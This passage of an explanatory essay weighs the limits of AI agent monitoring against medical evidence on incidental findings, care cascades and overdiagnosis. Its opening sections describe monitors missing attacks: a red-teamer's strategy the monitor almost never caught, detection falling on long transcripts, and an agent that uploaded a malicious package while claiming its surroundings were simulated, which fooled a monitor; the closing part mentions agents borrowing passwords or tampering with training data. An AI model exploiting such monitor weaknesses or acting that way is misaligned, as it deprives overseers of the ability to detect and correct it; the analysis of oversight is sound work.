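In this example, a perfect monitor would raise the overall figure from 50% to only 56%, while improving the filter stage from 70% to 90% would raise it to 65%. But the published tests mostly measure the monitor. Sampling can also lower the overall figure, because the monitor cannot flag a transcript it never reads. If it reads 60% of the bad transcripts, the figure falls from 50% to 30%.

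Multiplying the rates at which each stage passes on attacks gives the share that reaches human reviewers only if each rate applies to the attacks that the previous stage passed on. A filter tested on blatant attacks may pass on nearly all of them but miss many more of the ambiguous ones that a sensitive monitor sends it. Multiplying rates from separate tests can therefore overestimate the share of attacks that reviewers see.

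Catching half of all attacks may still be enough to expose a model that attacks repeatedly. Anthropic makes a version of this argument, expecting that a model willing to attack once would usually do so several times and that catching one attempt would alert staff to the problem. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one is 75% after two attempts and 97% after five. This helps much less if the first attempt does irreversible damage.

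The argument also weakens if a pipeline misses the same kind of attack every time. The second stage dropped both job deletions, which were of the same kind. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring found one strategy that the monitor almost never caught, even after it was changed to reason in writing. Ten attempts with that strategy would hardly be more likely to raise a flag than one. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to find and exploit such weaknesses without being told about them, so it keeps the details out of its public reports.

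Monitors can also miss more attacks when transcripts are long. On a set of 20 difficult test transcripts, the same monitor caught 87% of attacks. It caught 63% when staff added 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of harmless activity before the attack, and 32% when they added another 200,000 after it. Anthropic regards the last test as less representative, because in practice the monitor runs many times during a long transcript. But where the system samples only a small share of actions, the one check that covers a bad action may come long after it.

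The agent's own account of events can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its newer offline monitors on the cybersecurity incidents, they caught all but one, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor took this as true and judged that no real harm was occurring. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in all the incidents.

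### What outsiders cannot tell

GovAI's main criticism is that nobody outside the companies can work out the overall figure, which is 50% in the invented example. GovAI asks companies to report the share of staged attacks that reach human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks them to report how much of each type of agent use they monitor and how long detection takes. It wants staged attacks to resemble what a misaligned model would do, because the figures mean little otherwise.

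Anthropic's test of five planted transcripts partly addresses the first of these, but the company has published no figure for how often its researchers recognise an attack that reaches them. A reviewer who sees 50 transcripts a week, all chosen because they look alarming, might recognise attacks very well, or might come to expect another false alarm.

Many published rates also measure one automated system against another. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation with a user right after responding, and gives the conversation a priority for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It costs little to run, and Anthropic reports that it has revealed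 large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. But the 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it does not account for misuse that both systems miss.

Reading a random sample of what the machines discard would give more direct evidence. Anthropic has done something similar for the systems that monitor its models' training and score its behavioural tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and found few important misses. They had chosen a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that did not depend on the model's scores. But such a sample is too small to rule out rare errors. At ten minutes per transcript, a reviewer could read 180 in thirty hours. Even if all of them were harmless, up to about 1.7% of the discarded material could still be bad. For a pipeline that discards 95,000 flags a week, that could mean about 1,600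 real cases.

Outside reviewers have had little chance to do such sampling themselves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August edition for METR using only Anthropic's report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR has since obtained much broader access for its investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents. This access includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with employees, who may share confidential information.

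## What does an unexpected finding set off in medicine?

AI companies have published little about the work people do after they receive a flag. Medicine has better records, and one of its best-documented examples starts with an eye operation.

MDLinx's *99% of doctors have faced this diagnostic dilemma* describes a patient who needs cataract surgery. The operation is low-risk and the patient has no known heart disease, but the clinic orders a routine electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. The result is "nonspecific", meaning that it looks unusual but does not point to a particular disease. The patient then has a stress test, which records how the heart copes with exertion. Finally, like the man with the heart murmur, the patient has a catheterisation, and the doctors find no disease.

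The ECG was unlikely to help this patient. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, cite robust evidence that routine testing before cataract surgery does not improve outcomes. They also cite studies of healthy surgical patients in which up to 43% of preoperative ECGs looked abnormal in some way, and someone has to decide what to do about each abnormal result.

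### How often do scans show something unexpected?

Incidental findings are common on some scans and rare on others. O'Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues drew on 240 studies with about 627,000 patients in *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (2018). They counted as incidental any abnormality with no apparent connection to the patient's symptoms, including those in people without symptoms.

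| Scan | Patients with an incidental finding |
|---|---|
| CT (detailed X-ray scan) of the chest | 45% |
| CT of the colon, findings elsewhere in the body | 38% |
| MRI (magnetic scan) of the heart | 34% |
| MRI of the brain | 22% |
| MRI of the spine | 22% |
| Whole-body PET (radioactive tracer scan) | 2% |

The chance that an incidental finding is cancer depends heavily on the organ. About 42% of incidental findings in the breast were malignant, compared with 28% in the ovary, 17% in the colon, and fewer than 1% in the adrenal glands. Some of these estimates are rough. The true figure for the ovary could be anywhere from 11% to 48%.

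Even a finding that is almost never cancer can lead to years of follow-up. A 2009 US guideline advised doctors to rescan patients with adrenal growths that didn't need removal after three to six months, then every year for one or two years, for a total of two or three more scans. About 12% of adrenal findings come with a mild excess of the hormone cortisol, so cancer is not the only reason to investigate, but O'Sullivan and colleagues consider the repeated scans out of proportion to the risk of cancer. In one review of chest CTs that they drew on, 19 of the 917 findings that needed further investigation proved malignant, or about one in 48.

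The rates also depend on what a radiologist thinks is worth reporting, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found no agreed threshold. Another pooled analysis from 2018, *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging*, left out minor findings, and its rate for brain scans was about a tenth of the 22% in the table.

Several newer studies give one figure for all incidental findings and another for those that matter. *Age, Motion, Medical, and Psychiatric Associations With Incidental Findings in Brain MRI* (Tobe, Tu and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,072 children and adults. *Incidental findings during lung low‐dose computed tomography cancer screening* (2025) covers Australians and Canadians at high risk of lung cancer, and *Incidental findings on prostate MRI in a population-based screening setting* (2025) covers Swedish men aged 50 to 56. Private companies sell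 whole-body MRI to healthy people. A 2026 review, *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program*, reports incidental findings in up to 97% of those scans and cancer in 1% to 2%. In *Reply to Letter to the Editor* (2026), the radiologists Guniganti and Kierans accept the 97% but say that only 10% to 25% are significant or need follow-up.

| Scan | Any incidental finding | Significant, or needing follow-up |
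|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, adults | 54.9% | 7.1% |
| Chest CT for lung cancer screening | 72.8% | 10.3% |
| Prostate MRI | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| Whole-body MRI | up to 97% | 10–25% |

In the first three rows, about one in seven or eight people with a finding had one that called for action. But doctors also disagree about what calls for action. According to *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*, a 2025 review, estimates of how often lung screening turns up a significant finding range from 16% to 69%, because studies define "significant" differently. Radiologists in one Swedish region reported minor findings in 13% of prostate scans, compared with 5.8% in another region. The men were all about the same age, so the gap probably reflects the radiologists' habits more than the men's health.

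One scan can also produce several findings. *Identification and management of incidental findings* (2025) reports a median of seven per scan in lung screening of US veterans in Boston. A count of patients with at least one finding therefore understates how many findings doctors have to consider.

### What doctors report

*Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2019) reports on a survey emailed in early 2019 to 991 US internists, who are doctors specialising in adult medicine. The researchers received 376 completed surveys from doctors who qualified. They put the response rate at 44.7%, which allows for non-respondents who would not have qualified.

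Almost all the doctors (99.4%) had seen a cascade. Most (90.9%) had seen at least one lead to an important discovery that they could act on, and 94.4% had seen at least one that did not. Doctors saw the unproductive kind more often, with 31.1% seeing one at least monthly, compared with 14.8% for the productive kind. About three-quarters had seen an incidental finding lead to an invasive test, and half had seen one lead to a hospital stay.

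| Harm from cascades | Doctors who reported it |
|---|---|
| Psychological harm to a patient | 68.4% |
| Financial burden on a patient | 57.5% |
| Physical harm to a patient | 15.6% |
| The doctor's own time and effort wasted | 69.1% |
| The doctor's own frustration | 52.5% |
| The doctor's own anxiety | 45.4% |

These are shares of doctors, so they do not show how many patients were harmed. A doctor who had seen one physical injury in a long career would count towards the 15.6%.

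The doctors' answers about their most recent cascade give a better picture of a typical one. A third said the test that started it may not have been appropriate. For what to do next, 53.2% knew of no guideline, and another 8.1% said that nobody had followed the guideline. Harm to the patient or doctor occurred in 86.5% of cascades that found nothing important and in 81.8% of those that found something important. Both figures are so high partly because harm includes the doctor's wasted time and frustration.

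The doctors answered all these questions from memory, and they may remember a hidden cancer or an injured patient better than a repeat blood test that came back normal. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may therefore overstate how common valuable and harmful cascades are, and understate how common it is for cascades to lead nowhere. Doctors with strong feelings about cascades may also have been more likely to reply.

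Experience with cascades does not clearly lead doctors to order fewer tests. After a cascade that found something important, about a third of doctors became more likely to order the same initial test again, while about a third became less likely to after one that found nothing important. Most doctors had been through both, so the two effects may largely cancel out.

### Why do doctors pursue findings they doubt?

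In a companion study, Ganguli's team gave the same 376 internists written cases in which no evidence showed what to do next. According to MDLinx, 62.4% said they would do further tests.

The team also asked why doctors had followed up their most recent incidental finding. About 59% said it had seemed clinically important. The other 41% gave different reasons, and could choose more than one.

| Reason | Share of the doctors who did not cite clinical importance |
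|---|---|
| Norms in their practice or community | 49.7% |
| Concern about a lawsuit | 35.7% |
| Another doctor's advice | 26.0% |
| The patient's request | 24.2% |

Doctors often make these decisions out of fear of missing something. In the survey, 47.3% of doctors said their most recent finding made them worry about an undiagnosed chronic disease, and 44.2% about a new cancer. One doctor in an interview study described feeling compelled to chase "a ghost that is expensive". Ganguli points out that no test can reduce the risk of cancer to zero. A doctor who wants certainty therefore has no obvious point at which to stop testing, even when disease is already very unlikely.

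Fear of lawsuits is far more common than lawsuits. Of the doctors who pursued their most recent finding, 30.8% were concerned about being sued. About a fifth of all the doctors surveyed had ever faced a malpractice suit, and 11.4% of those, or about 2% of the whole group, had faced one for failing to follow up an incidental finding. The fear may still be reasonable, since such suits could be rare partly because doctors follow up so many findings.

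Norms can keep a cascade going even when nobody expects to find disease. A doctor who leaves an odd ECG alone must justify that choice to colleagues who would have ordered a stress test, but ordering the test needs no explanation. Specialists may also be quicker to investigate. In the Medicare study of cataract patients, the odds of further heart care were 26% higher when a heart specialist, rather than a primary care doctor, performed the ECG. The specialists' patients may have seemed sicker to begin with, so specialists' habits may explain only part of the difference.

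Patients' wishes appear to matter less. Only 20.1% of doctors who pursued a finding said the patient had asked them to. Doctors also gave little weight to money. Fewer than one in five thought changes to how patients or insurers pay would reduce the harm from cascades, compared with 42% for malpractice reform. But doctors may be unaware of how payment affects their decisions, or reluctant to admit it.

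### How much extra care follows one test?

A doctor who remembers a patient's stress test cannot know whether the patient would have had one anyway. To find out, Ganguli and colleagues examined claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, for 110,183 people aged 66 or over who had cataract surgery and no known heart disease. Of these, 12,408 had a routine ECG before surgery. The other 97,775, the comparison group, had no ECG, stress test or heart ultrasound beforehand.

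Within 90 days, 15.9% of the ECG group had at least one further heart test, visit or treatment that might have followed from the ECG. But people of this age often see doctors about their hearts anyway. Over a similar period, the ECG group had 50 such events per 100 people and the comparison group had 37. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and where people lived, the researchers attributed 10.9 extra events per 100 patients to the ECG. Some of those may have been further routine tests before surgery, and excluding them lowers the figure to 5.1.

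| Care attributed to the ECG (higher estimate) | Extra events per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| All heart tests | 8.0 |
| Heart ultrasounds | 2.9 |
| Stress tests | 2.0 |
| First visits to a heart specialist | 1.4 |
| Catheterisations | 0.15 |

Cascades that reach catheterisation are rare, with about one extra catheterisation for every 670 ECGs. Most of the additional work is ordinary tests and visits.

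The researchers estimated the cost at up to $565 per patient, about ten times the price of the ECG. Across Medicare, that comes to roughly $35 million a year, on top of $3.3 million for the ECGs themselves. These estimates are less certain than the event counts. At 10.9 extra events per 100 patients, $565 per patient works out to about $5,200 per event, which is a lot for what were mostly tests and visits. A few expensive hospital stays may account for much of it. Total Medicare spending was also $1,707 higher per patient in the ECG group, three times the heart-related difference. Either the cascades spread into other kinds of care, or doctors had ordered ECGs for people who were sicker in ways that insurance claims do not record.

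Pickering, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades Following Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, made a similar comparison among 635,824 US veterans having low-risk procedures. Those who had an ECG received 52.4 extra services per 100 patients, about five times the Medicare figure, but the extra cost was only $138 per patient. Both studies found many repeat tests and follow-up visits but few invasive procedures. Their estimates of how much care one ECG sets off differ, but they covered different operations and health systems and may have counted services differently.

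Such tests are common in routine care. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) found that 19% of 75,275 Medicare patients had a routine ECG, urine test or thyroid test at their annual wellness visit.

*Liver function tests in patients with hypertension in primary care* (Al Harthi, Whiting and Watson, 2024), a newer British study, measures the work that follows a false alarm, using the records of 30,000 patients with high blood pressure. Their doctors had ordered liver tests, which national guidelines do not recommend for such patients. Within a year, 0.5% of the patients were diagnosed with liver disease. The tests were abnormal for 61% of those patients and 26% of the rest, so only about one in 83 patients with an abnormal result received that diagnosis.

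Over the next six months, patients with a false alarm averaged 10.5 consultations, compared with 8.6 for patients with normal results and no liver disease. Multiplying the difference of 1.9 by the 261 false alarms per 1,000 patients tested gives the first row below.

| Extra work after false alarms | Per 1,000 patients tested |
|---|---|
| Consultations | 496 |
| Appointments for blood tests | 209 |
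| Referrals | 26 |

The same 1,000 tests would correctly signal liver disease in about three patients, so each correct result comes with roughly 150 extra consultations for other people. The test may not have caused all of those consultations, because an abnormal result can be a sign of another illness that would have brought the patient back to the doctor anyway. Many of the false alarms may also have been undiagnosed liver disease, since an estimated 25% to 35% of people worldwide have fatty liver disease.

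Averages also hide how unevenly follow-up work is spread across patients. *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population*, a Swiss study from 2025, gives follow-up costs for 15 people with incidental findings. The average was about $3,400, but the median was about $870. One patient with a liver growth, who needed several scans, surgery and a hospital stay, accounted for 78% of the total. A clinic that planned for the median case would be badly unprepared for that patient.

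### When the finding is a treatable disease

Some incidental findings save people from serious illness. In the internists' survey, 59% of doctors had seen a cascade uncover a cancer and 65% a chronic condition. In a commentary on the survey, quoted by MDLinx, the doctors John Mandrola and Daniel Morgan say that an odd ECG is more likely to lead to needless tests, but that it sometimes reveals disease in the left main coronary artery, which supplies much of the heart.

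An unexpected finding can also give doctors good reason to suspect cancer. A 2026 study, *Significant Incidental Findings in the National Lung Screening Trial*, followed 26,445 people who had CT scans to look for lung cancer. A third had a significant finding unrelated to lung cancer. Those whose finding suggested a different cancer were more likely than other participants to be diagnosed with one within a year. This makes ignoring such findings hard to defend, but it does not prove that the patients lived longer, since some cancers would never have caused harm and others may be no easier to treat when found early.

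Doctors who see a finding can still fail to act on it. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* (2026) covers emergency patients whose scans unexpectedly showed a possible tumour. About 72% went straight home, and most discharge summaries contained no follow-up plan. If one of those growths was an early cancer, the patient may have gained nothing from its detection.

In a 2010 study described in CancerNetwork's *Handling incidental findings*, 35 of 567 people with incidental findings received treatment for them over three years. Six people, about 1% of those with a finding, clearly benefited from treatment, and three were worse off because of it. These figures leave out the worry and expense of the hundreds who needed no treatment.

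How much worry a finding causes may depend on who explains it. At Guniganti and Kierans's hospital, nurse practitioners go through whole-body MRI results with patients and tell them whether they need follow-up. In the two radiologists' experience, most findings explained this way cause no significant distress or unnecessary follow-up. However, they are describing their own hospital's service, and they have no comparison group.

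### Do other patients lose care?

A finding can crowd out other care within a single appointment. In *Incidental Finding?*, the doctor Ofri describes a patient whose emergency scan had revealed a mass on an adrenal gland. Arranging the tests took up the whole visit and more, leaving no time for the patient's diabetes, depression, arthritis, obesity and high cholesterol. These were all known illnesses, while the mass had less than a 1% chance of being cancer, by O'Sullivan and colleagues' estimate.

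It is harder to show that one patient's cascade takes care away from others. Al Harthi and colleagues cite an estimate that British family doctors already spend one and a half to two hours a day reviewing test results. Their own figures imply about one extra consultation for every two patients tested. If a practice has no free appointments, other people must wait longer, but the study did not measure those waits. The Medicare and veterans studies compared tested patients with untested ones and did not look for people who might otherwise have had the appointments.

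Other sources describe the loss without measuring it. *When Numbers Lie*, a 2025 case report, describes a patient whose blood test wrongly showed a severe shortage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Doctors gave a transfusion and urgently examined the patient's stomach with a camera, but found nothing. The report argues that other patients might have needed those resources more, but identifies no patient who went without. *The Current Impact of Incidental Findings Found during Neuroimaging on Neurologists' Workloads* (Booth and Boyd-Ellison, 2015) used interviews to study the burden on neurologists. Interviews can show what doctors find burdensome, but not how many patients they would otherwise have seen.

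The loss also depends on how much spare capacity a hospital has. *Beyond Imaging Overuse* argues that low-value scans take up capacity that patients with stronger reasons for a scan could use, and that the benefit of avoiding a scan depends partly on whether the hospital uses the freed capacity well. By the same logic, an extra stress test delays nobody if the machine would have stood idle, but at a fully booked clinic it could delay a patient with chest pain. To measure that harm, researchers would have to compare other patients' waiting times and late diagnoses at clinics that order many such tests with those at clinics that order few.

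## Can finding more real cases do no good?

Much of the follow-up work doctors do after unexpected findings comes from false alarms, which a more accurate test would reduce. But correct findings can also lead to work that helps nobody. In overdiagnosis, unlike in a false positive, the disease is real and further tests will confirm it, but it would never have caused harm.

The disease may never progress, or may progress so slowly that the person dies of something else first. As *Screening and overdiagnosis* points out, this overdiagnosis is more likely the earlier a test finds the disease before symptoms would appear. A tumour that would cause symptoms in 20 years threatens most 40-year-olds but very few 90-year-olds, so a pathologist cannot recognise overdiagnosis from the tumour alone.

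### Why nobody can name the overdiagnosed patient

Suppose surgeons remove a small thyroid tumour from a 50-year-old woman, who then lives to 85. Either the operation saved her or the tumour was harmless, and her medical history looks the same in both cases. She will probably believe the operation saved her life. To find out whether it did, her doctors would have had to leave the tumour alone and wait.

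*The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that doctors often cannot tell whether a particular patient was overdiagnosed, so most estimates compare large groups. If people who have more tests get many more diagnoses but die of the disease just as often, many of the extra diagnoses probably did no good.

According to autopsy evidence in *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* (Francis, Davies and colleagues, 2026), about 10% of people die with a small papillary thyroid cancer, the most common type, without ever knowing they had it. A sensitive enough test could therefore correctly diagnose cancer in about one person in ten, nearly all of whom would have been fine without the diagnosis.

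### Thyroid screening in South Korea

South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. The programme did not include thyroid cancer, but many clinics already had ultrasound machines and sold neck scans as an extra for $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in 2014 that thyroid cancer diagnoses had risen 15-fold since 1993 while the death rate had stayed the same, according to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*.

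Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea*, examined the records of 5,796 thyroid cancer patients. Diagnoses rose from 6.4 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 40.7 in 2008, and tumours under 20 mm accounted for 94% of the increase. Screening found 15% of the cancers in 1999 and 56% in 2008.

In *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), about 93% of patients had surgery. More than a month after the operation, some adults still needed care for paralysed vocal cords or for damage to the nearby glands that control calcium.

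| Year | New diagnoses | Patients with lasting complications | Deaths from thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15,943 | 3,043 | 322 |
| 2009 | 32,480 | 5,654 | 342 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 6,937 | 358 |
| 2015 | 25,165 | 4,294 | 331 |

Between 2006 and 2012, annual diagnoses rose by about 28,000 and the number of patients with lasting complications rose by about 3,900, while deaths hardly changed. About two-thirds of patients had radical surgery, after which they needed thyroid hormone for life.

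Level deaths alone do not prove overdiagnosis. Deaths would also have stayed level if thyroid cancer had really become more common and screening had led to a cure for every extra case. Under that explanation, though, the cures would have had to match the increase year after year, and deaths should have changed when diagnoses fell by 43% after 2012.

Comparing income groups provides a further check. In the two years to mid-2014, 26% of the richest fifth of adults had a thyroid screening test, compared with 12% of the poorest fifth. The richest fifth also had 75% more diagnoses in 2012, but a slightly lower death rate. Richer people had fewer cases of lung cancer and stroke, which are harder to overdiagnose, and fewer deaths from them. Kang and colleagues conclude that the thyroid pattern is evidence of overdiagnosis.

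Screening may still have saved some lives. The age-adjusted death rate fell from 1.0 per 100,000 adults in 2006–2010 to 0.8 in 2011–2015. Even if screening caused the entire drop, it prevented only about 75 deaths a year among 38 million adults, compared with 28,000 extra diagnoses. Screening probably did not cause all of it, because *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) found that the death rate began falling in 2002 for men and 2004 for women, early in the boom.

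In 2014, a group of Korean doctors publicly criticised thyroid screening. Diagnoses fell by 25% that year and 21% the next. They had already fallen by 3% in 2013, and Oh and colleagues suggest that new guidelines on examining thyroid lumps may have started the decline. The criticism seems to have sped it up considerably.

The fall did not last. *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types* (Jung and Jung, 2026) reports 35,440 diagnoses in 2023, about ten times as many as in 1999.

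Francis and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that 72% to 94% of papillary thyroid cancers diagnosed in the United States from 1991 to 2019 were overdiagnosed, affecting roughly 550,000 to 730,000 people. They counted a cancer as overdiagnosed if it would not have killed the patient. Some of these patients might have become ill from the cancer later, so the share it would never have harmed is probably lower.

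### Why survival rates make screening look better than it is

Koreans with thyroid cancer have a five-year relative survival rate of 100.2%, according to The Financial News' *Korean men are getting this cancer the most* (2026). This means they are slightly more likely to be alive five years after diagnosis than other people of the same age and sex. This is probably because most of these cancers are harmless and people who pay for extra scans are healthier than average.

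The same article gives a survival rate of 92.7% for all cancers found early and 27.8% for those that had already spread to distant organs, and presents the difference as proof that early diagnosis is critical. Early diagnosis may well help, but survival rates would be higher for cancers found early even if early diagnosis saved nobody.

One reason is lead-time bias. Suppose a patient is diagnosed with cancer at 67, when symptoms appear, and dies of it at 70. That patient doesn't count as a five-year survivor. If a scan finds the same cancer at 62 and treatment makes no difference, the patient still dies at 70 but now counts as a five-year survivor. For 100 such patients, scanning raises five-year survival from 0% to 100% without extending anyone's life.

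The other reason is length bias. Slow-growing cancers stay detectable for longer before they cause symptoms, so a scan is more likely to find them. Suppose 100 fast-growing and 100 slow-growing cancers become detectable each year.

| | Fast cancers | Slow cancers |
|---|---|---|
| New cases per year | 100 | 100 |
| Time detectable before symptoms | 6 months | 4 years |
| Cases that a single round of scans finds | 50 | 400 |
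| Five-year survival, with or without a scan | 20% | 90% |

Without scans, 55% of patients survive five years. Scans find cancer in 450 people, and 82% of them survive five years, because 400 of them have the slow kind.

Overdiagnosis is the extreme case of length bias, in which the cancer stays harmless for the rest of the patient's life. *Size Increment During Surveillance in Papillary Thyroid Cancer* calls the detection of so many small thyroid cancers a severe form of length bias. If 10 of 100 patients die, survival is 90%. If doctors then diagnose 900 more people with harmless cancers, survival rises to 99%, even though the same 10 people die.

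This arithmetic also works in reverse, which complicates a more recent warning from Korea. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) followed 434,228 patients in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*. Thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 patients per year rose from 0.76 among those diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Kim and colleagues ask whether doctors had begun to overlook dangerous cancers.

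The death rate per patient rose 3.6-fold, more than the drop in diagnoses alone would explain. Diagnoses fell by a little under half, so if doctors had only stopped diagnosing harmless cancers, the number of deaths would have stayed the same and the rate would have risen about 1.8-fold. Shorter follow-up may explain some of the rest, because patients with advanced cancer tend to die soon after diagnosis and the 2018 group had at most two years of follow-up. The data include no tumour stages, so missed cases remain a possible explanation.

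Deaths per 100,000 people in the whole population are a better measure of screening, because earlier diagnosis dates and extra harmless cases don't change the number of deaths or the size of the population.

### How much breast cancer do screening programmes overdiagnose?

In Korea, the rise in diagnoses was so large that almost any method would reveal overdiagnosis. Breast screening is harder to judge, because it prevents some deaths and the excess of diagnoses is smaller. Researchers disagree about how much of that excess is overdiagnosis.

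Randomised trials are the most direct way to measure overdiagnosis. At first, the screened group has more diagnoses, partly because scans find cancers early. After screening ends, the comparison group should catch up as its cancers cause symptoms, and any excess that remains is overdiagnosis. *Harms and benefits of mammographic screening for breast cancer in Brazil* uses only trials that never offered screening to the comparison group, and counts cancers until five years after the trial. Screening the comparison group at the end would overdiagnose some of those women too and hide part of the excess.

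*Benefits and harms of mammography screening* (2015) uses an overdiagnosis estimate of 31%, from US data with over 25 years of follow-up, and describes it as consistent with the trials. It calculates that 15 of every 1,000 women invited to screening for 20 years will be overdiagnosed.

Another method compares regions. For many years, Denmark offered organised screening to only about 20% of its population. Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark*, compared areas with and without organised screening and estimated overdiagnosis at 35% before adjustments and 33% after. If screening had only led to earlier diagnoses, older women who had left the programme should have had far fewer cancers than usual, but the drop was small. This method's weakness is that regions can differ in other ways that affect cancer rates.

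Researchers can also model how tumours grow and how often women die of other causes. *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (Ryser and colleagues, 2022) does this for women screened every two years from age 50 to 74. It estimates that 15% of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed. About 6% of the cancers found would never have progressed, and in the other 9% the woman would have died of something else first. A Dutch study, *Impact of mammographic screening and advanced cancer definition*, assumes a rate of 10% but also tests 0% and 30%, because nobody knows the true rate.

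Some of the disagreement comes from using different denominators, as *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis* describes. Suppose a programme invites 1,000 women to screening and 60 are diagnosed with breast cancer, 30 of them through screening. A similar group without screening has 50 cases even after long follow-up, so the programme overdiagnosed 10 women. Those 10 are 33% of the cancers found by screening, 17% of all cancers in the invited group, and 1% of the women invited. They also make the number of diagnoses 20% higher than without screening.

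Other disagreements are harder to settle, including how long follow-up should last and whether to count abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. *Overdiagnosis Due to Screening Mammography for Breast Cancer among Women*, a 2023 review, lists both. Many of those growths would never become invasive, so counting them tends to raise the estimate of overdiagnosis. Follow-up that is too short also raises it, because cancers that screening only found earlier are counted as extra cases.

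The number of overdiagnosed women for each death avoided is easier to compare and more useful to a woman deciding whether to attend screening. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* (2023) puts it at 1.25 by age 85. It also cites a 2012 European estimate of about a half and a Danish estimate of between a third and a half. Even the least favourable of these figures leaves a real benefit. Whether screening is worthwhile depends partly on how a woman weighs a small chance of avoiding death against a similar chance of needless cancer treatment.

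### Lung screening saved lives despite its false alarms

The US National Lung Screening Trial tested a scan with a very low positive predictive value. From 2002 to 2004, it enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 who were heavy smokers or had quit within the previous 15 years. Researchers randomly assigned half to yearly low-dose CT scans for three years and the other half to chest X-rays on the same schedule.

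The trial's main results appeared in *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (2011). About 24% of the CT scans were positive, and 96.4% of those were false alarms. Sixteen people in the CT group died within 60 days of an invasive test, although the tests may not have caused these deaths. Six of the sixteen did not have lung cancer. Radiologists have since adopted stricter rules for what counts as a positive scan.

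Yet 443 people in the X-ray group died of lung cancer, compared with 356 in the CT group, whose rate was 20% lower. The CT group's death rate from all causes was also 6.7% lower. Because the trial counted deaths in two randomly assigned groups, lead-time and length bias cannot explain the difference.

A 2019 follow-up, *Lung Cancer Incidence and Mortality with Extended Follow-up in the National Lung Screening Trial*, counted 1,147 lung cancer deaths in the CT group and 1,236 in the X-ray group over about 12 years. The relative difference had shrunk to about 8%, since both groups kept developing cancers after the scans stopped, but the absolute difference was 89 deaths, compared with 87 before. If screening had only delayed those deaths by a few years, the gap would have closed.

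The longer follow-up also lowered the estimate of overdiagnosis. *Overdiagnosis in Low-Dose Computed Tomography Screening for Lung Cancer* (Patz and colleagues, 2014) reported 120 more lung cancers in the CT group than in the X-ray group, and concluded that about 18% of the cancers found by CT screening were overdiagnosed. By 2019 the excess had fallen to 20 cancers, or about 3%, so most of the apparent overdiagnosis had been early diagnosis. The true figure may be a little higher, because X-ray screening can also lead to overdiagnosis.

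### When finding more cases helps

Korean thyroid screening led doctors to diagnose tens of thousands of real cancers, but treating them saved few lives, if any. In the American lung screening trial, nearly all the positive CT scans were false alarms, but screening prevented about three deaths per 1,000 people. So the number of real cases a test finds and the share of its alarms that are correct aren't enough to show whether it is worthwhile. Finding more cases helps only if the extra cases would have done harm, an effective response exists, and responding early works better than responding late. Lung cancer usually meets all three conditions, because it is often fatal and surgeons can cure many patients before it spreads but few afterward. Most small thyroid cancers would not have done harm, so they fail the first condition. Even when all three conditions hold, the benefit has to outweigh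 the harm of following up false alarms.

The same conditions apply to AI monitors. A flag on the agent that borrowed a colleague's password is correct, but investigating it prevents no harm if the colleague would gladly have shared the password and the agent changed only the one file. All three conditions hold if an agent tampers with the training data for the next model. Staff can remove the bad data, and removing it before training is much easier than repairing a finished model.

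A company that counts only how many flags are confirmed and resolved could repeat the mistake of judging screening by survival rates. As its monitor becomes more sensitive and finds more trivial violations, a larger share of incidents will end without damage, even if the number of damaging incidents stays the same.

Recording minor flags can be worth the time even when none of the flagged actions would have caused harm. Unlike thyroid tumours in 500 patients, which are separate diseases, 500 small workarounds by copies of one model may come from a single habit. The next workaround might do real damage, and a change in training could correct the habit in every copy at once.

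Finding 500 minor cases is a stronger reason to look for a common cause than to investigate each one. Suppose staff read 20 of the 500 at random and find that 15 involve borrowed passwords. They can then be fairly confident that between half and nine-tenths of the whole set do, which is enough to justify looking for a common cause. The other 480 can wait, unless something about one of them suggests that it is not minor.

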